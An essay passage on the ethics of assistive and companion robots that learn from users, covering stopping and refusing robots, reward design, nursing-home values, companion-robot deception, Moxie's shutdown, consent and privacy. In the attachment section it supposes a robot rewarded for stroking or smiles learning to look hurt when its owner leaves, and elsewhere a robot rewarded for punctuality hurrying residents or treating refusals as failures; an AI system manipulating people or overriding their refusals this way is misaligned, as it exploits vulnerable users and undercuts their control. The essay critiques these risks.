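Someone with a severe physical disability may understand what a robot is doing wrong and still be unable to stop it. Robohub's *robotic assistive devices for independent living* points out that these machines can exceed the speed and force of human movement, so a user may not react fast enough when one behaves unexpectedly. If a user takes two seconds to select "stop" with an eye tracker, an arm moving at 25 cm per second travels 50 cm in that time.

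Such users may also be unable to correct the robot by showing it what to do. Aman Behal, who studies assistive robots at the University of Central Florida, told Disability Insider that robots need many demonstrations to learn a new task and that people with disabilities often can't provide them.

Refusing the robot can also mean losing the help. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brenda Marquis, who uses a motorised wheelchair, and her husband, who has dementia and a brain injury. They could not recruit enough home carers. A University of New Hampshire laboratory now runs a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in their flat. The robot reminds him to eat and drink and leads him through exercises, first asking, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no". This makes refusing simple, provided the robot accepts the answer. Nothing in the ABC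 article suggests that the robot learns by RL.

If a robot like this did learn from its users, it would be a mistake to count continued use as a reward, because people in the couple's position might keep a robot they disliked if the alternative was no help at all. Developers could make refusal easier by separating the learning from the service. One button would stop the robot from experimenting and return it to the last behaviour the user was happy with, without stopping the meal reminders. Users who can't press a button would need another way to do this, and a relative or carer should be able to do it too.

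### What people in one nursing home wanted

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, interviewed 23 people (residents, care staff, therapists, relatives and bystanders) about a planned robot that would find nursing-home residents, remind them about therapy and guide them there. They asked participants to pick the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's six tasks. Safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy came up, as did calmness and collaboration, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

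The robot had two aims, to get residents to therapy on time and to reduce the staff's work. Both were reasonable, but a robot rewarded for punctual arrivals would, like Brian, treat a resident who preferred to stay in bed as a failure. It might also hurry people instead of keeping them calm. Only five of the 23 participants were residents, so a reward based on the whole group's priorities could easily reflect the staff's timetable more than the residents' wishes.

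Zhong and Schmiedel also describe an ethical framework by Sorell and Draper that puts autonomy above other values in robots for older people at home. Older people and carers in several countries discussed the framework and agreed with this priority, except where safety was at risk. This supports having the robot accept a user's refusal in ordinary cases and refer dangerous refusals to a person.

### Attachment and deception

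Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether comforting people with companion robots wrongs them. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow argued that owners benefit mainly by mistaking the robot for a real animal, consciously or not, and that it is unethical to build a product that encourages this. In a 2006 paper with Linda Sparrow, he added that robots cannot meet older people's emotional needs, and that pressure to save money would leave them with less human contact.

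Amanda and Noel Sharkey share many of these worries but are less categorical. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), they listed deception, loss of privacy and loss of human contact among the risks, but accepted that carefully introduced robots could improve older people's lives. They later argued that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to. This applies particularly well to RL, because a robot rewarded when people stroke it or smile at it may learn to look hurt when its owner leaves, although no designer chose that behaviour.

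In 2016, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replied to such "doom scenarios" by arguing that deception in care is not always wrong and that robots don't necessarily deceive. Other defenders point to people's enjoyment. In *A Pilot Study on Using an Intelligent Life-like Robot as a Companion* (2017), older people with dementia and depression rated the robot Ryan's photo album 4.3 out of 5 and its music 4.2. One called Ryan "just enjoyable". In Desai's *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (2026), the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler argues more modestly that AI can supplement human company but not fully replace it.

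Sparrow never doubted that people could enjoy a robot dog, so their enjoyment doesn't refute his argument about delusion. That argument is weaker for the many people who know the robot is a machine and like it anyway than for a person with advanced dementia who believes a robot seal is alive. Even then, a carer who took the seal away to correct that belief would do the person little good.

Current projects could test the argument about human contact. *Could robots help tackle loneliness* (Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis, Robohub, 2026) describes a British scheme that offers AI personas on an app to lonely older people, some of whom are waiting for a human befriender. The organisers want to supplement the befrienders, not replace them. Their success will depend partly on whether anyone still works to shorten the waiting list once the people on it have the app. The article also mentions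 a trial of robotic pets in West Berkshire care homes, and *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (Euronews, 2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are testing conversational robots.

There seems to be no public evidence that Ryan or any of these recent systems learns from its users by RL. Paro, a robotic baby seal used in dementia care, is an exception. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, has described a simple form of RL in which stroking Paro strengthens whatever behaviour came just before, and hitting it weakens that behaviour. Terao and colleagues cite studies in which Paro improved older people's moods and made them less dependent on nursing staff, but these studies don't show whether the learning contributed.

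### When the robot goes away

Attachment to a robot is riskier when a company can end the relationship. Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children aged about 5 to 10, relied on its maker's servers. In December 2024 the maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. It warned that Moxie would stop working, told most owners that it couldn't refund them, and offered parents a letter to help explain the loss to their children. It later released OpenMoxie, software that let technically capable owners run the robot from a home computer. There seems to be no public evidence that Moxie used RL to learn from children.

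A research team can prepare children for the end of a study, but parents had much less time to prepare their children for losing Moxie, and those children may have believed that a friend was dying. People with dementia who lose a robot might be distressed without being able to say what is missing.

Users also lose any adaptation the robot has learned from them. A child who moved from the tutor Kiwi to a new robot would need about ten more sessions before the level of challenge began to settle. This loss is avoidable because what Kiwi learned about challenge amounted to 50 numbers, which a family could keep in a small file. Developers could publish the format and make basic functions work without a server. They could also set aside money for a few months of service after a closure, though a company running out of money will find this promise the hardest to keep.

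### Consent to behaviour that nobody can yet describe

A consent form normally describes what will happen, but the developers of a learning robot don't know exactly what it will do in three months. They can still list its possible actions, explain what it is trained to increase, and state its limits and the date of the next review. The shopping-mall robot Sota had six ways of speaking, which anyone could hear in a few minutes. A patient could agree to a robot coach that never asks for more than one repetition more than in the previous session, without knowing how many it will ask for in three months. A list of possible actions would tell people very little about a robot that composes its own speech.

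Developers should also say plainly that the robot will experiment. Few people would guess that a robot sometimes takes actions other than the one with the best estimated result. If developers later change the reward or add new actions, the original agreement no longer covers what the robot does, so they need to ask again.

A parent usually consents for a child, but the child should still be able to end a session. Someone else may have to consent for a person with dementia who can't make the decision, but that consent shouldn't override the person's own reactions on the day. Someone who pushes the robot away or becomes upset has withdrawn, even if the consent form is signed. A person may also understand the robot in the morning but not in the afternoon, so asking a short question before each session is better than relying on one signature at the start.

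### What the recordings reveal

The choice of reward largely determines how much a learning robot's records intrude on privacy. Kiwi needed the game, the level and the number of mistakes to choose a level of challenge, which comes to about 300 numbers for 100 games. A tutor rewarded for smiles has to keep a camera pointed at the child's face throughout.

Recordings can remain in use for years. The 2025 analysis of gaze, for example, used recordings of autistic children from the 2018 Jibo study. The research was useful, but a parent who agrees to a month of filming may not expect the recordings to be used seven years later. Recordings may also capture visitors, and Zhong and Schmiedel note that nursing-home residents might tell a robot private information about their relatives.

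Kim and colleagues studied a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. When an older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff wanted to respect the request immediately, while caregivers thought that watching was part of their duty. The researchers used these responses to design software that works out a person's joint positions from the camera images without storing them. This removes the most embarrassing material, but a log of when someone uses the bathroom and which reminders they refuse is still sensitive.

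Deleting a user's recordings doesn't undo what the robot learned from them. If a robot has learned from only one person, its developers can reset it. If a shared policy was trained on many people's data, removing one person's influence may mean retraining it without that person's data. A consent form should say whether the developers will do that.

*Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that some US states already subsidise companion robots through public health programmes. Clara Xie, a PhD student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to such a robot, and the personal data in it, after its owner dies. The same question applies to a policy that a robot has learned from one person over several years, because it may reveal what calmed them, upset them or made them give in.
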